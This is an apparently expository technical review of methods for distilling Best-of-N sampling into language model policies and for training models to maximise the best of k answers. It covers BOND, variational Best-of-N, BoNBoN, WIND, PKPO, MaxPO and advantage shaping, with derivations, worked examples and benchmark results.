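The paper calls the improvement consistent and significant. "Consistent" is fair, but the head-to-head comparisons, which Google's Gemini model judged, are weaker support for "significant" because the gaps are at most 0.03 on a three-point scale and the paper gives no error margins. The gain of nearly nine points on GSM8K is stronger evidence. It is a little surprising, since the training prompts were conversational, and may reflect abilities that J-BOND preserved by staying closer to the base policy.

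The preprint *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune several models it released, including Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1.

### Variational Best-of-N: reward the rank

Amini and colleagues arrived at the same target independently but use the backward KL alone. Their objective is close to

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log F(r(x,y))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

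which they prove is a lower bound on the exact one. They maximise it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

The main advantage is that the scale of the reward no longer matters. In standard RLHF, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a developer who switches reward models has to tune β again. Ranks stay the same under any change that keeps the order of the scores. A single answer with an extremely high score also can't dominate the gradient, because no rank exceeds 1. The drawback, as with win rate, is that it no longer matters how much better one answer scores than another.

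N becomes a coefficient in the objective, and raising it requires no extra samples. However, F must be estimated for every prompt before training. Amini and colleagues compared small-sample estimates with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 prompts. The difference was statistically significant on 6% of prompts with five samples and on none with 250. The 6% figure is weak evidence that five samples are enough, because a test on so few can detect only very large differences. Their training runs are more persuasive, since 32 samples per prompt gave results competitive with much larger samples when N was 10, and took ten minutes to process on one GPU.

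The film-review experiment compared many models trained at different strengths. A model was on the Pareto front if no other trained model had both a better result and a smaller KL divergence. Variational Best-of-N produced half of the models on the front, whether results were measured by win rate or average reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, produced 42% of the front for win rate but only 10% for average reward. PPO on the standard RLHF objective produced 4% for win rate and 33% for average reward. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all of them.

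Sessa and colleagues object that estimating ranks in advance is impractical with millions of prompts. They ran a variant of the method on Gemma 7B with N from 4 to 512 and found that J-BOND had the better trade-off. But the variant used J-BOND's crude two-sample reward instead of a proper rank estimate. The experiment therefore mostly supports J-BOND's moving anchor and two-sided divergence, and doesn't show how the original method would do with good rank estimates.

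### BoNBoN: learn from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, doesn't use reinforcement learning. It draws N answers per prompt, keeps the best and the worst, and uses the formula for π_N to calculate how far apart the probabilities of those two answers should be.

The derivation is short. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to u^(N−1), where u is its rank, and log u averages −1/N for the best of N answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. The log factors of the two should therefore differ on average by

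$$(N-1)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right),$$

which is 1 for N = 2, 5.5 for N = 4 and about 18.1 for N = 8. BoNBoN penalises the squared difference between this number and the gap the policy currently has. In similar methods the size of the gap is a setting that the developer must tune, and here N determines it.

BoNBoN also adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, because the policy could otherwise reach the gap by making both answers less likely. In tests on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with N = 8, the trained model reached a high win rate with little change in the length of its answers. Models trained with other methods had to drift further from the base policy to win as often.

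Amini and colleagues got much worse results from BoNBoN. It supplied only 4% of the Pareto front for win rate and 7% for reward on film reviews. They were testing a rival to their own method, on different tasks and models. They also gave DPO six answers per prompt but BoNBoN only two. Still, a method derived from the exact target should not be this sensitive to the setting, and the disagreement remains unexplained. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applies BoNBoN to code generation alongside DPO.

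### WIND: where repeated distillation ends up

If Best-of-2 is repeated with nothing to keep the policy close to the base policy, the effective N grows without bound. In the limit, the policy gives only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) also studies a version that mixes some of the base policy back in at every round, and proves that it converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. In this game, each policy maximises the average log of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as the other's, minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy.

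WIND, short for win rate dominance, drops the logarithm, so each policy maximizes its probability of winning. This requires much less sampling, because the result of one comparison between two answers, 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of a win probability but gives no usable estimate of its logarithm, since log 0 is minus infinity. In each round, WIND draws two answers per prompt from the current policy, compares them, and fits the next policy by least squares.

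The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten, WIND scored 8.20, compared with 7.78 for a variant of J-BOND and 7.91 for SPPO, an earlier self-play method. WIND also scored highest on GSM8K, with 77.2% compared with 76.1% for the J-BOND variant and 74.9% for SPPO, and it generated its training data faster. SPPO scored higher than WIND on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 80.9% to 79.3%. The comparison omits the starting model's scores, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improved it.

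The theory behind the shortcut is a bound by Yang, Mei and colleagues on the distance between the equilibria of the two games. The bound shrinks exponentially as β falls, but it also grows with the number of possible answers, so it is weaker for language than it looks. With only 1,000 possible answers, of which the best has a base probability of 1%, β must be below about 0.0003 before the bound excludes any possible distance, and at that β both policies already give the top answer almost every time.

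At larger β, WIND's policy differs from Best-of-N. For continuous scores and small β, its equilibrium has a win rate of about 1 − β over the base policy and a KL divergence of about 1/(2β) − log(1/β). At β = 0.1, WIND wins 90% of the time with a KL divergence of 2.70 nats, while Best-of-N wins 97.5% of the time at the same divergence. WIND's win rate is lower because it optimises against an opponent as strong as itself, and favouring the highest-scoring answers even more adds little to the win rate over the base policy.

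| Method | What it learns from | Answers per prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | The best answer only | N, once | Poor trade-off between reward and KL on film reviews |
| J-BOND | The better of two anchor answers, plus a penalty for losing to both | 3 per step | GSM8K 54.2% against 45.4% for RLHF (Gemma 7B) |
| Variational Best-of-N | The log of each answer's rank | 32 to 200 in advance, then the policy's own | Half of the Pareto front on film reviews |
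| BoNBoN | The gap between best and worst | N, once | High win rate with little change in length |
| WIND | Comparisons between the policy's own answers | 2 per round | MT-Bench 8.20 against 7.78 for a J-BOND variant (Llama-3-8B) |

### How close is the copy?

In the most direct test, Amini and colleagues trained a summariser with 2.8 billion parameters for N = 100 and judged it with a larger reward model not used in training. They varied the temperature. Lower temperatures make a model favour its most likely words more strongly. Actual Best-of-N had the highest win rate and reward at every temperature. Variational Best-of-N clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1.

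The tie is important because sampling at temperature 1 leaves the trained distribution unchanged, and that distribution is the one meant to match Best-of-N. The advantage at low temperatures is useful in practice, but it shows only that the policy's most likely answers are good, which is a weaker result than reproducing Best-of-N. It is encouraging that the model did about as well on other subjects, since the team trained it only on Reddit posts about relationships.

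Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with RLHF on Gemma but never with Best-of-N sampling, so they showed that it is a good way to train a policy, but not that it recovers the quality of a known N. J-BOND doesn't require the developer to choose a strength of regularisation in advance, which they present as an advantage, but reward and KL divergence keep rising throughout training, so the developer still has to choose when to stop. That choice sets the strength of optimisation, as N does in Best-of-N sampling, but it is harder to reverse. Someone who finds that Best-of-64 exploits flaws in the reward model can switch to Best-of-8 for the next request, whereas a distilled policy needs an earlier checkpoint or another training run.

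Even a perfect copy of Best-of-N is less varied than the base policy. Half of the answers Best-of-16 returns come from the top 4% of the base policy's answers, ranked by score, and for Best-of-1,024 the figure is the top 0.07%. That slice may still contain many different texts if the prompt is open-ended, but it will contain very few if the prompt has one standard answer. The backward KL can narrow the output further. The papers on BOND report rewards and divergences but no direct measure of variety.

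### One good answer or a good set

Distilling Best-of-N into a policy also helps someone who draws several answers, if the copy is perfect and the scorer is reliable. Each draw from the copy is already the best of N, so the best of k draws is distributed like the best of kN draws from the base policy. In the gambling example, four draws from a perfect copy of Best-of-4 would earn 0.941.

No policy in that example can be a perfect copy, because none can tell in advance which gambles will succeed. The following table shows what happens when each method gets as close to Best-of-4 as it can:

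| Policy | How often it gambles | Average reward, one answer | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 0.375 | 0.697 |
| Forward KL (fine-tuning on winners) | 43% | 0.392 | 0.678 |
| Equal mixture, as in BOND | 25% | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Backward KL, as in variational Best-of-N | 12% | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| Best possible for max@4 | 75% | 0.312 | 0.732 |

Each step that improves the single answer makes the set of four worse. All three distilled policies gamble less than the base policy, but more gambling helps when drawing four answers, because only one has to succeed. The example is deliberately harsh, since a real model can learn to recognise some of the gambles that pay off, but the two goals conflict to the extent that it can't.

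The distillation objective depends only on the distribution of one answer. It gives an answer the same credit whether the other samples would repeat it or all fail. Under max@k, an answer adds value only when it scores higher than the rest of the set, so it can be worth giving a risky attempt more probability than its average score would suggest.

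## View three: train the model for the selection it will face

Suppose a coding assistant writes eight programs for each request, runs the tests on all eight and shows the user only the best one. Ordinary RLVR trains the model as though the user would see every program. An approach that fails seven times in eight therefore earns a low average reward, even if the eighth attempt solves a problem that no other approach solves. The third view is that a developer who will keep only the best of k answers should train the model to maximize the reward of that best answer.

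Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, argue for training a model with its inference procedure in mind whenever that procedure combines several samples, as majority voting does. They concede that training without a procedure in mind keeps the model from specialising too early, but a developer who knows the procedure in advance may then get less from it than they could. Walder and Karkhanis add that scoring each sample separately gives the model no credit for what a set of samples achieves together, which they say limits exploration on hard problems.

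The argument depends on the developer knowing roughly how many answers each request will get, and on a scorer being there to choose among them. If either condition fails, the trained model can perform badly. In the gambling example, a user who sees only one answer does much worse with the policy that is best for ten draws than with one that always plays safe.

### The gradient of an expected maximum

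The probability of drawing k particular answers independently is the product π(y₁|x)⋯π(y_k|x). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so applying ∇π = π ∇log π (the log-derivative trick) to the whole set gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\max_{j \le k} r(x,y_j)\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient, except that each answer's gradient is multiplied by the best reward in the set instead of the answer's own reward. If one answer earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the update makes all eight more likely. The formula is still correct on average, because bad answers also appear in sets where nothing succeeds, but it is very noisy. Tang and colleagues note that its variance grows in proportion to k, whereas the variance of an ordinary gradient averaged over k answers shrinks in proportion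 to 1/k.

A fairer rule credits each answer only for what it adds. The best reward among the other k − 1 answers doesn't depend on answer i, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. If W stands for that best reward, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{max@}k = k\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\; \mathbb{E}_W\big[\max(r(x,y) - W,\, 0)\big]\Big].$$

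Nishimori and colleagues call the inner average the "expected improvement." It is how much an answer is expected to raise the maximum of the set.

In the gambling example, when the policy gambles half the time and k = 4, a safe answer helps only if the other three answers all earn nothing, so its expected improvement is 0.026. A gamble pays off only a quarter of the time, but when it does, it usually beats the other answers, so its expected improvement is 0.090. Training therefore makes gambling more common. The policy stops changing when it gambles about 75% of the time, because both kinds of answer then have an expected improvement of 0.089.

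A small increase in an answer's reward raises the maximum only if the other k − 1 answers all score lower. For k = 4, the chance of that is 73% for an answer at the 90th percentile of the current policy, 12.5% at the median and 0.1% at the 10th percentile. Max@k training therefore acts mostly on answers near the top of the range, whereas distillation with BOND mostly removes the worst answers.

### Averaging over every group of k

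Laboratories usually draw more answers per prompt than the k they are training for. With n = 16 and k = 4, there are 1,820 ways to choose four answers, and each group of four is a fair sample of what a user might get. Averaging over all 1,820 groups extracts more information from the same 16 answers than splitting them into four separate groups. Walder and Karkhanis's method, Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO), computes this average without listing the groups.

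It works by sorting. Put the rewards in ascending order, r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎. Answer i is the best member of exactly $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ groups, because the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 answers below it. The average maximum over all groups is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{max@}k} = \sum_{i \ge k} r_{(i)}\, \binom{i-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The sum starts at k because no group of k can have its maximum any lower in the order.

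For the gradient, multiply this estimate by the sum of all n log-probability gradients. A group that leaves out answer i is independent of it, so its contribution to the gradient of answer i averages to zero and the calculation can drop it. What remains is a weight for each answer, the total of the maxima of the groups that contain it, divided by the number of groups:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}\, r_{(i)} + \sum_{j>i,\; j \ge k} \binom{j-2}{k-2}\, r_{(j)}\right].$$

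The first term covers the groups in which answer i is the best. The other terms cover groups that contain i but whose best member is some higher answer j. Since i and j take two places in such a group, the remaining k − 2 members come from the j − 2 other answers below j. The weights of neighbouring answers differ by only a couple of terms, so a single pass through the sorted list computes all of them. This takes negligible compute compared with generating the answers.

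Training a model for best-of-k without bias takes at least k answers per prompt, so best-of-64 takes at least 64. For right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the success rate p, and Walder and Karkhanis cite a classical theorem that n samples can give unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree n or less.

The answers must also be independent. *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective* (2026) shows that the same weights stay unbiased when independent answers come from different distributions, such as different starting points. The weights fail when repeats are not allowed, because each draw then depends on the earlier ones. Removing duplicates to get a more varied batch would therefore require a different estimator. *Poly-EPO* (2026) extends the averaging from the maximum to any score of a set of answers and gets the right gradient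 up to a positive constant.

### Four answers, taken two at a time

Suppose the model gives four answers to a prompt, with rewards 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the developer is training for k = 2. The six possible pairs have maxima 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7. The formula gives the same result, since (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/6 = 0.7.

The raw weights s are 0.283, 0.283, 0.333 and 0.500. Even the answer with zero reward has a sizeable positive weight, because one of its three pairs also contains the best answer. Almost all of that weight comes from other answers' rewards, so comparing each answer with a baseline is much more informative. Takashiro and colleagues propose the advantage uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ is the average maximum of the groups of k that contain answer i, and vᵢ is the average maximum of the groups of k that don't.

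| Reward | Pairs with it (u) | Pairs without it (v) | Max@2 advantage (u − v) | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.567 | 0.833 | −0.267 | −0.425 |
| 0.2 | 0.567 | 0.833 | −0.267 | −0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.733 | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.400 | +0.600 | +0.575 |

The ordinary advantage is the reward minus the batch mean of 0.425. The answer that scored 0.5 beats that mean, so ordinary training makes it more likely, while max@2 training makes it less likely. Only one of the three pairs that include it also contains the answer that scored 1, compared with two of the three pairs that leave it out. A 0.5 is better than a 0 or a 0.2, but it takes a place in the pair that the best answer could have filled, and here the second effect is larger.

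The two worst answers have the same advantage although their rewards differ, and the same is true of the bottom k answers in any batch. One of them can be the maximum only in the group made up of all of them, so they share the credit equally. When k is large, the advantages for much of the batch don't show which failures came closest.

### Which baseline to subtract

Tang and colleagues studied the case k = n, where there is only one group. They define an answer's advantage as the best reward in the group minus the best reward among the other answers. This is zero for every answer except the best one, whose advantage is its reward minus the second-best reward. With the four rewards above and k = 4, the top answer has an advantage of 0.5 and the others have an advantage of 0.

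The estimate is unbiased but often zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is non-zero only when exactly one of the k answers is correct. If two or more are correct, none gets credit, because the best reward would be the same without it. For k = 8, exactly one answer is correct 39% of the time if the success rate is one in eight, 7% if it is one in a hundred, and 3% if it is one half.

PKPO applies the same subtraction inside every possible group of k answers and averages over the groups. Walder and Karkhanis call it leave-one-out-minus-one, because each answer is compared with the best of k − 1 others. The averaging makes non-zero advantages more common. With 16 answers, k = 8 and a success rate of one half, at least one answer has a non-zero advantage in 77% of batches, compared with 6% if the developer splits the 16 into two separate groups of eight. The average gradient is the same in both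 cases, but PKPO's updates are smaller and more frequent.

Takashiro and colleagues object that PKPO's advantages are never negative. PKPO's gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average over many batches. But its advantages are not centred, meaning that they don't sum to zero within each batch. Each update therefore raises the probability of some sampled answers and directly lowers none. A poor answer becomes less likely only because better ones gain more, and an answer that comes up by luck gets a boost it may not deserve. These boosts average out over many batches, but they add noise to each one.

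In ordinary reinforcement learning the repair is easy. As *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows, subtracting the mean of the whole group or the mean of the other answers gives the same gradient up to a factor of (n − 1)/n, which the learning rate can absorb. With PKPO's advantages this no longer works. An answer's expected improvement depends on the answers it competed against, so the mean over the *other* answers still depends on answer i. The following table puts all the versions for k = 2 on one scale:

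| Reward | PKPO | PKPO minus the others' mean | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.367 | −0.267 |
| 0.2 | +0.067 | −0.278 | −0.267 |
| 0.5 | +0.267 | −0.011 | −0.067 |
| 1 | +0.767 | +0.656 | +0.600 |

The middle column is biased. Its average gradient is that of a blend of n/k − 1 parts max@k to one part max@(k − 1). Here the blend is equal parts max@2 and ordinary average reward, which is why the answer that scored 0.5 comes out almost neutral. With 16 answers and k = 4, the blend is three parts max@4 to one part max@3, so the error is much milder.

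Takashiro and colleagues' method, MaxPO, removes the dependence with a leave-two-out baseline. The baseline for answer i is the mean expected improvement of the other answers, each recalculated as if i had never been in the batch. For the top answer in the example, this gives 0.167 instead of 0.111, because the other three answers no longer compete with it. The result is unbiased, sums to zero in every batch, and equals uᵢ − vᵢ exactly.

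The sum is zero because each group of k appears k times among the u averages, once for each member, and n − k times among the v averages, once for each non-member. Dividing by the number of groups in each average makes the two totals equal. Takashiro and colleagues call uᵢ − vᵢ the canonical advantage, since any baseline built only from the competing answers leads to it once the leave-two-out step is added.

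It has a simpler form too. The overall estimate of max@k is a weighted average of uᵢ and vᵢ, so

$$u_i - v_i = \frac{n}{n-k}\big(u_i - \widehat{\text{max@}k}\big).$$

A developer can therefore subtract the plain batch mean from the raw weights s and rescale, without the leave-two-out calculation. Bagirov and colleagues compare their method against this mean-centred version, to which they add GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

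Tang and colleagues' second estimator fits the same scheme. They subtracted the average advantage from each answer's advantage to reduce noise, and accepted that this biases the gradient. The altered method optimises the average maximum after leaving out one of the k answers, which is max@(k − 1). The altered advantage is also proportional to the canonical advantage for that smaller set. When k = 8, the bias therefore amounts to training for seven answers instead of eight, which seems unlikely to matter.

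The benefit of centring is less settled than its algebra. In a simulation with eight draws from a fixed menu of options, Takashiro and colleagues found that centring reduced gradient variance more as the number of options grew, which is encouraging for language. It helped most at moderate k. The baseline uses only n − 2 answers for its comparisons, so it gets noisy as k approaches n and is undefined at k = n. When they trained a small Llama model with k = 2, their estimate of gradient variance was 77.4% lower at the end of training than under PKPO. That estimate is a proxy derived from the optimiser's running averages, though they used the same proxy for both methods.

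Walder and Karkhanis had also tried a baseline made from groups that exclude answer i. Their formula is proportional to uᵢ − vᵢ·n/(n − 1), which is nearly the canonical advantage. In their toy problem, where the policy draws a number from a bell curve, this estimator had higher variance than leave-one-out-minus-one, so the two teams ranked almost the same pair of estimators in opposite orders. The toy problem has one adjustable parameter, while a language model has billions, so Takashiro and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to real training. Walder and Karkhanis also report that their ordinary k = 1 runs diverged unless they centred the rewards.

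### Reaching pass@k from GRPO

With right-or-wrong rewards there is a shortcut. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula for pass@k at a success rate of p, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\; \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

For any single prompt, this gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, but its length is multiplied by k times the probability that the other k − 1 answers all fail. With k = 8, this multiplier is about 89 times as large for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as for one it solves half the time. Pass@k training therefore weights prompts by difficulty. It gives no extra credit for a second, different solution to a problem the model already solves, and the sign changes in the four-answer example can't occur without partial rewards.

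This makes it possible to train for pass@k by rescaling the advantages of an existing method, which researchers call advantage shaping. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with GRPO. The method first treated whole groups as correct or incorrect, with groups assembled at random from the sampled answers. It then replaced the random groups with exact formulas. Let p̂ be the share of correct answers in the batch and q the estimated pass@k. The advantages are

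$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

For eight answers and k = 4, they compare with GRPO's as follows:

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO (correct / wrong) | Pass@k Training (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
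| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

In each row, the shaped advantages are a fixed fraction of GRPO's, and the fraction falls as the prompt gets easier. With six correct answers out of eight, every group of four contains a success, so the prompt no longer contributes to training. In a comparison with 32 answers per prompt, training was steadier with the exact formulas than with random groups, where pass@k dropped sharply around step 400.

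Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) showed in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that, with many answers per prompt, these rescaled advantages maximise (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k) rather than pass@k itself. This function always rises with pass@k, so a perfect policy is still the best one. The arcsine comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Plain GRPO, the case k = 1, maximises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p.

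The distortion changes how much each improvement is worth. Under plain GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate from 0 to 10% or from 90% to 100% is worth 0.64, while raising it from 45% to 55% is worth only 0.20. Under the shaped version with k = 4, going from 0 to 10% is worth 0.31, from 45% to 55% is worth 0.05, and from 90% to 100% is worth 0.005. Under direct optimisation of pass@4, going from 90% to 100% is worth even less, at 0.0001.

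Dropping the easy prompts can go too far, since a model that solves a problem three times in four still has something to learn. Pass@k Training therefore also tests a blend that weights the shaped advantage by the batch's success rate, p̂, and GRPO's own advantage by 1 − p̂. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with 16 answers and k of 6 or more, this blend is almost the same as multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂. Because that factor doesn't depend on k, the blend then amounts to a general preference for hard prompts, much like Kimi 1.5's sampling rule, and any success it has is weak evidence for optimising pass@k in particular.

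Takashiro and colleagues reach the same formulas from the opposite starting point. Before division by the standard deviation, the shaped advantages equal the canonical uᵢ − vᵢ times (n − k)/n. Deriving the gradient of an expected maximum and adjusting GRPO therefore lead to nearly the same update, so a developer's choice between them matters less than the number of names suggests. PKPO's uncentred version is the main exception.

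### Reusing answers from an older policy

All of these estimators assume that the answers come from the current policy. In practice, generating answers takes so long that laboratories make several updates with each batch, and after the first update the answers are slightly out of date. Training on them is called off-policy. The usual correction multiplies each answer's term by the ratio

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)},$$

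so that an answer which has become 10% more likely since it was drawn counts 10% more.

Under max@k an answer's value depends on the rest of its group, and the probabilities of those answers have changed too. Bagirov and colleagues show that the correct factor for a group is the product of the ratios of all k members. The sorted weights relied on counting the groups with the same best answer, which worked because those groups contributed equally. Counting is no longer enough because each group now has its own factor. Adding up the groups one at a time is infeasible for large batches, since there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 answers from 64.

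Bagirov and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the policy has barely moved. They write ρᵢ = 1 + δᵢ, with δᵢ close to zero. Multiplying out the product and dropping every term that contains two or more δs leaves 1 plus the sum of the δs, and sums can be counted. For the groups that contain answer i and have a higher answer j as their best member, the correction multiplies the count $\binom{j-2}{k-2}$ by

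$$1+\delta_i+\delta_j + \frac{k-2}{j-2}\sum_{l<j,\; l \ne i} \delta_l.$$

Answers i and j belong to all of these groups, so their δs appear every time. Any other answer l below j belongs to only a share (k − 2)/(j − 2) of them. For the groups in which i is itself the best, the same reasoning multiplies the count $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ by

$$1+\delta_i + \frac{k-1}{i-1}\sum_{l<i} \delta_l.$$

In the four-answer example, suppose the answer that scored 1 has become 10% more likely and the others haven't changed. The raw weights rise from 0.283, 0.283, 0.333 and 0.500 to 0.300, 0.300, 0.350 and 0.550. The weaker answers gain too, because each has one pair with the top answer and that pair is now more common. A standard GRPO update would leave out this effect because it corrects each answer only for its own ratio.

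The exact sum can be computed without the exponential work of listing every group, although Bagirov and colleagues describe the sum itself as exponentially hard to compute. For fixed i and j, the sum is ρᵢρⱼ times the total of all products of k − 2 ratios chosen from the other answers below j. A simple recursion that adds one answer at a time computes these totals, known as elementary symmetric polynomials, in roughly n × k steps. Their experiments used eight answers per prompt, so even a full list would have had at most 70 groups. A better argument for the approximation is that products of ratios can vary widely. If k = 8 and every answer has become 20% more likely, the exact factor is 4.3 and the approximation is 2.6.

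The approximation becomes less accurate as the ratios move away from 1. With every ratio at 1.02, it gives 1.16 and the exact product is 1.17, a negligible error. But each ratio is for a whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token compound. If each of 256 tokens (the length limit in Bagirov and colleagues' experiments) becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the answer is 1.29. Their code caps extreme values of δ, and with three passes over each batch the method had the highest max@128 on four of five coding benchmarks. Reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per answer would need either much smaller updates or the exact sum.

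## Training for selection by a learned reward model

The max@k estimators in the previous section use a single score both to pick the best answer in a set and to measure how good that answer is. This works when the score comes from unit tests. A chat service picks answers with a reward model, though, and what matters is whether people like the answer it picked. If r is the score that selects and R is the true reward, the developer wants to maximise

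$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y^*)\big], \qquad y^* = \arg\max_i\, r(x, y_i),$$

and max@k is the special case where r and R are the same.

Selection by a learned reward model changes which answers deserve credit. An answer's contribution is the true reward of the selected answer minus the true reward of the answer that would have been selected without it. This is zero for every answer that isn't selected. For the selected answer, it is that answer's true reward minus the true reward of the reward model's second choice, which can be negative, unlike under max@k. For example, if the top-scored answer has a true reward of 0.2 and the second choice has a true reward of 1, the selected answer's contribution is −0.8. Training for selection by an imperfect reward model therefore has to reduce the probability of overrated answers as well as increase the probability of good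 ones.

### Inference-aware fine-tuning

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) begins with a supervised version of the problem. The developer has a dataset of expert answers and wants the output of Best-of-N, not a single sample, to match them. Training for this requires the gradient of log π_N(y|x), but Best-of-N contains an argmax, which jumps from one answer to another and so has no useful derivative.

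They get around this with the result by Gui and colleagues that Best-of-N is almost the same as an exponential reweighting by rank:

$$\pi_N(y|x) \approx \frac{1}{Z_\pi(x)}\,\pi(y|x)\, \exp\big(\lambda_N Q_\pi(x,y)\big).$$

Here Q is the win rate of y, the probability that it scores at least as high under r as a fresh answer from the policy. The constant λ_N makes the KL divergence equal to that of Best-of-N, which gives about 4.9 for N = 4 and 33 for N = 32. Every part of this expression has a gradient. For an answer y, leaving out the normalising constant Z, it is

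$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \;-\; \lambda_N\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y') > r(x,y)\}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x)\Big].$$

The first term makes y more likely, and the second lowers the probability of answers that would beat y in the selection. The supervised gradient is the average of g over the expert answers minus its average over the model's current Best-of-N winners. Chow and colleagues interpret the subtraction as a guard against overfitting.

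The reinforcement-learning gradient uses the same g:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\; g(y)\big],$$

where b is the average true reward of the winners. When a winner is better than average, the update raises its probability and lowers that of the answers the verifier would have put ahead of it. When a winner is worse than average, both signs flip. A fresh answer outranks a Best-of-N winner only one time in N + 1, but λ_N is close to N + 1 for large N, so the two effects have similar weight.

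The argmax is less of an obstacle to the reinforcement-learning objective than the paper suggests, because the log-derivative trick works on a whole set of answers whatever rule selects among them. The approximation adds a different estimator, which takes a lot of compute because each winner requires N samples. For large N, the team suggests replacing the winners with samples from a model distilled from Best-of-N, trained as in BOND.

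When rewards are 0 or 1 and the verifier is always right, no approximation is necessary. If the policy fails on a prompt with probability p, then

$$\pi_N(y|x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y|x)\; p^{N-1} & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong,} \\[4pt] \pi(y|x)\; \dfrac{1-p^N}{1-p} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct.} \end{cases}$$

The developer can then train on correct winners alone, each with the weight

$$\bar g_N(p) = \frac{N p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N},$$

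which rises from 0 to 1 as the failure rate grows. For N = 32, the weight is 0.85 on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.13 on one that it solves 10% of the time. On a prompt that it solves half the time, the weight is below one in a hundred million. Multiplied by how much selection favours correct answers, it gives exactly the pass@k gradient of the previous section, with k = N.

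A second version also uses winners that are wrong, with weight Np/(1 − p). The paper's lemma adds this term, but its algorithm subtracts it. Working out the averages shows that the lemma's sign gives the exact gradient. With the algorithm's sign, the average update for a prompt keeps its direction but becomes (1 + p)/(1 − p) times as long, or 19 times as long when the model succeeds 10% of the time. As written, the algorithm therefore favours hard prompts much more than pass@N does.

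### What the training gained

The main experiments used Gemma 2B. For mathematics, the team trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and tested on another 500. The learned verifier was a separate Gemma 2B that predicted whether a solution was correct. For code, they trained on the MBPP benchmark and tested on HumanEval.

| Test | Selector used in training | Base model | After training |
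|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best of 32 by the learned verifier | Learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, single answer | Learned verifier | 22% | 26% |
| MATH, pass@32 | True correctness | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | True correctness | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Standard reinforcement learning for a single answer reduced HumanEval pass@16 to 59.8% and slightly reduced pass@32 on MATH.

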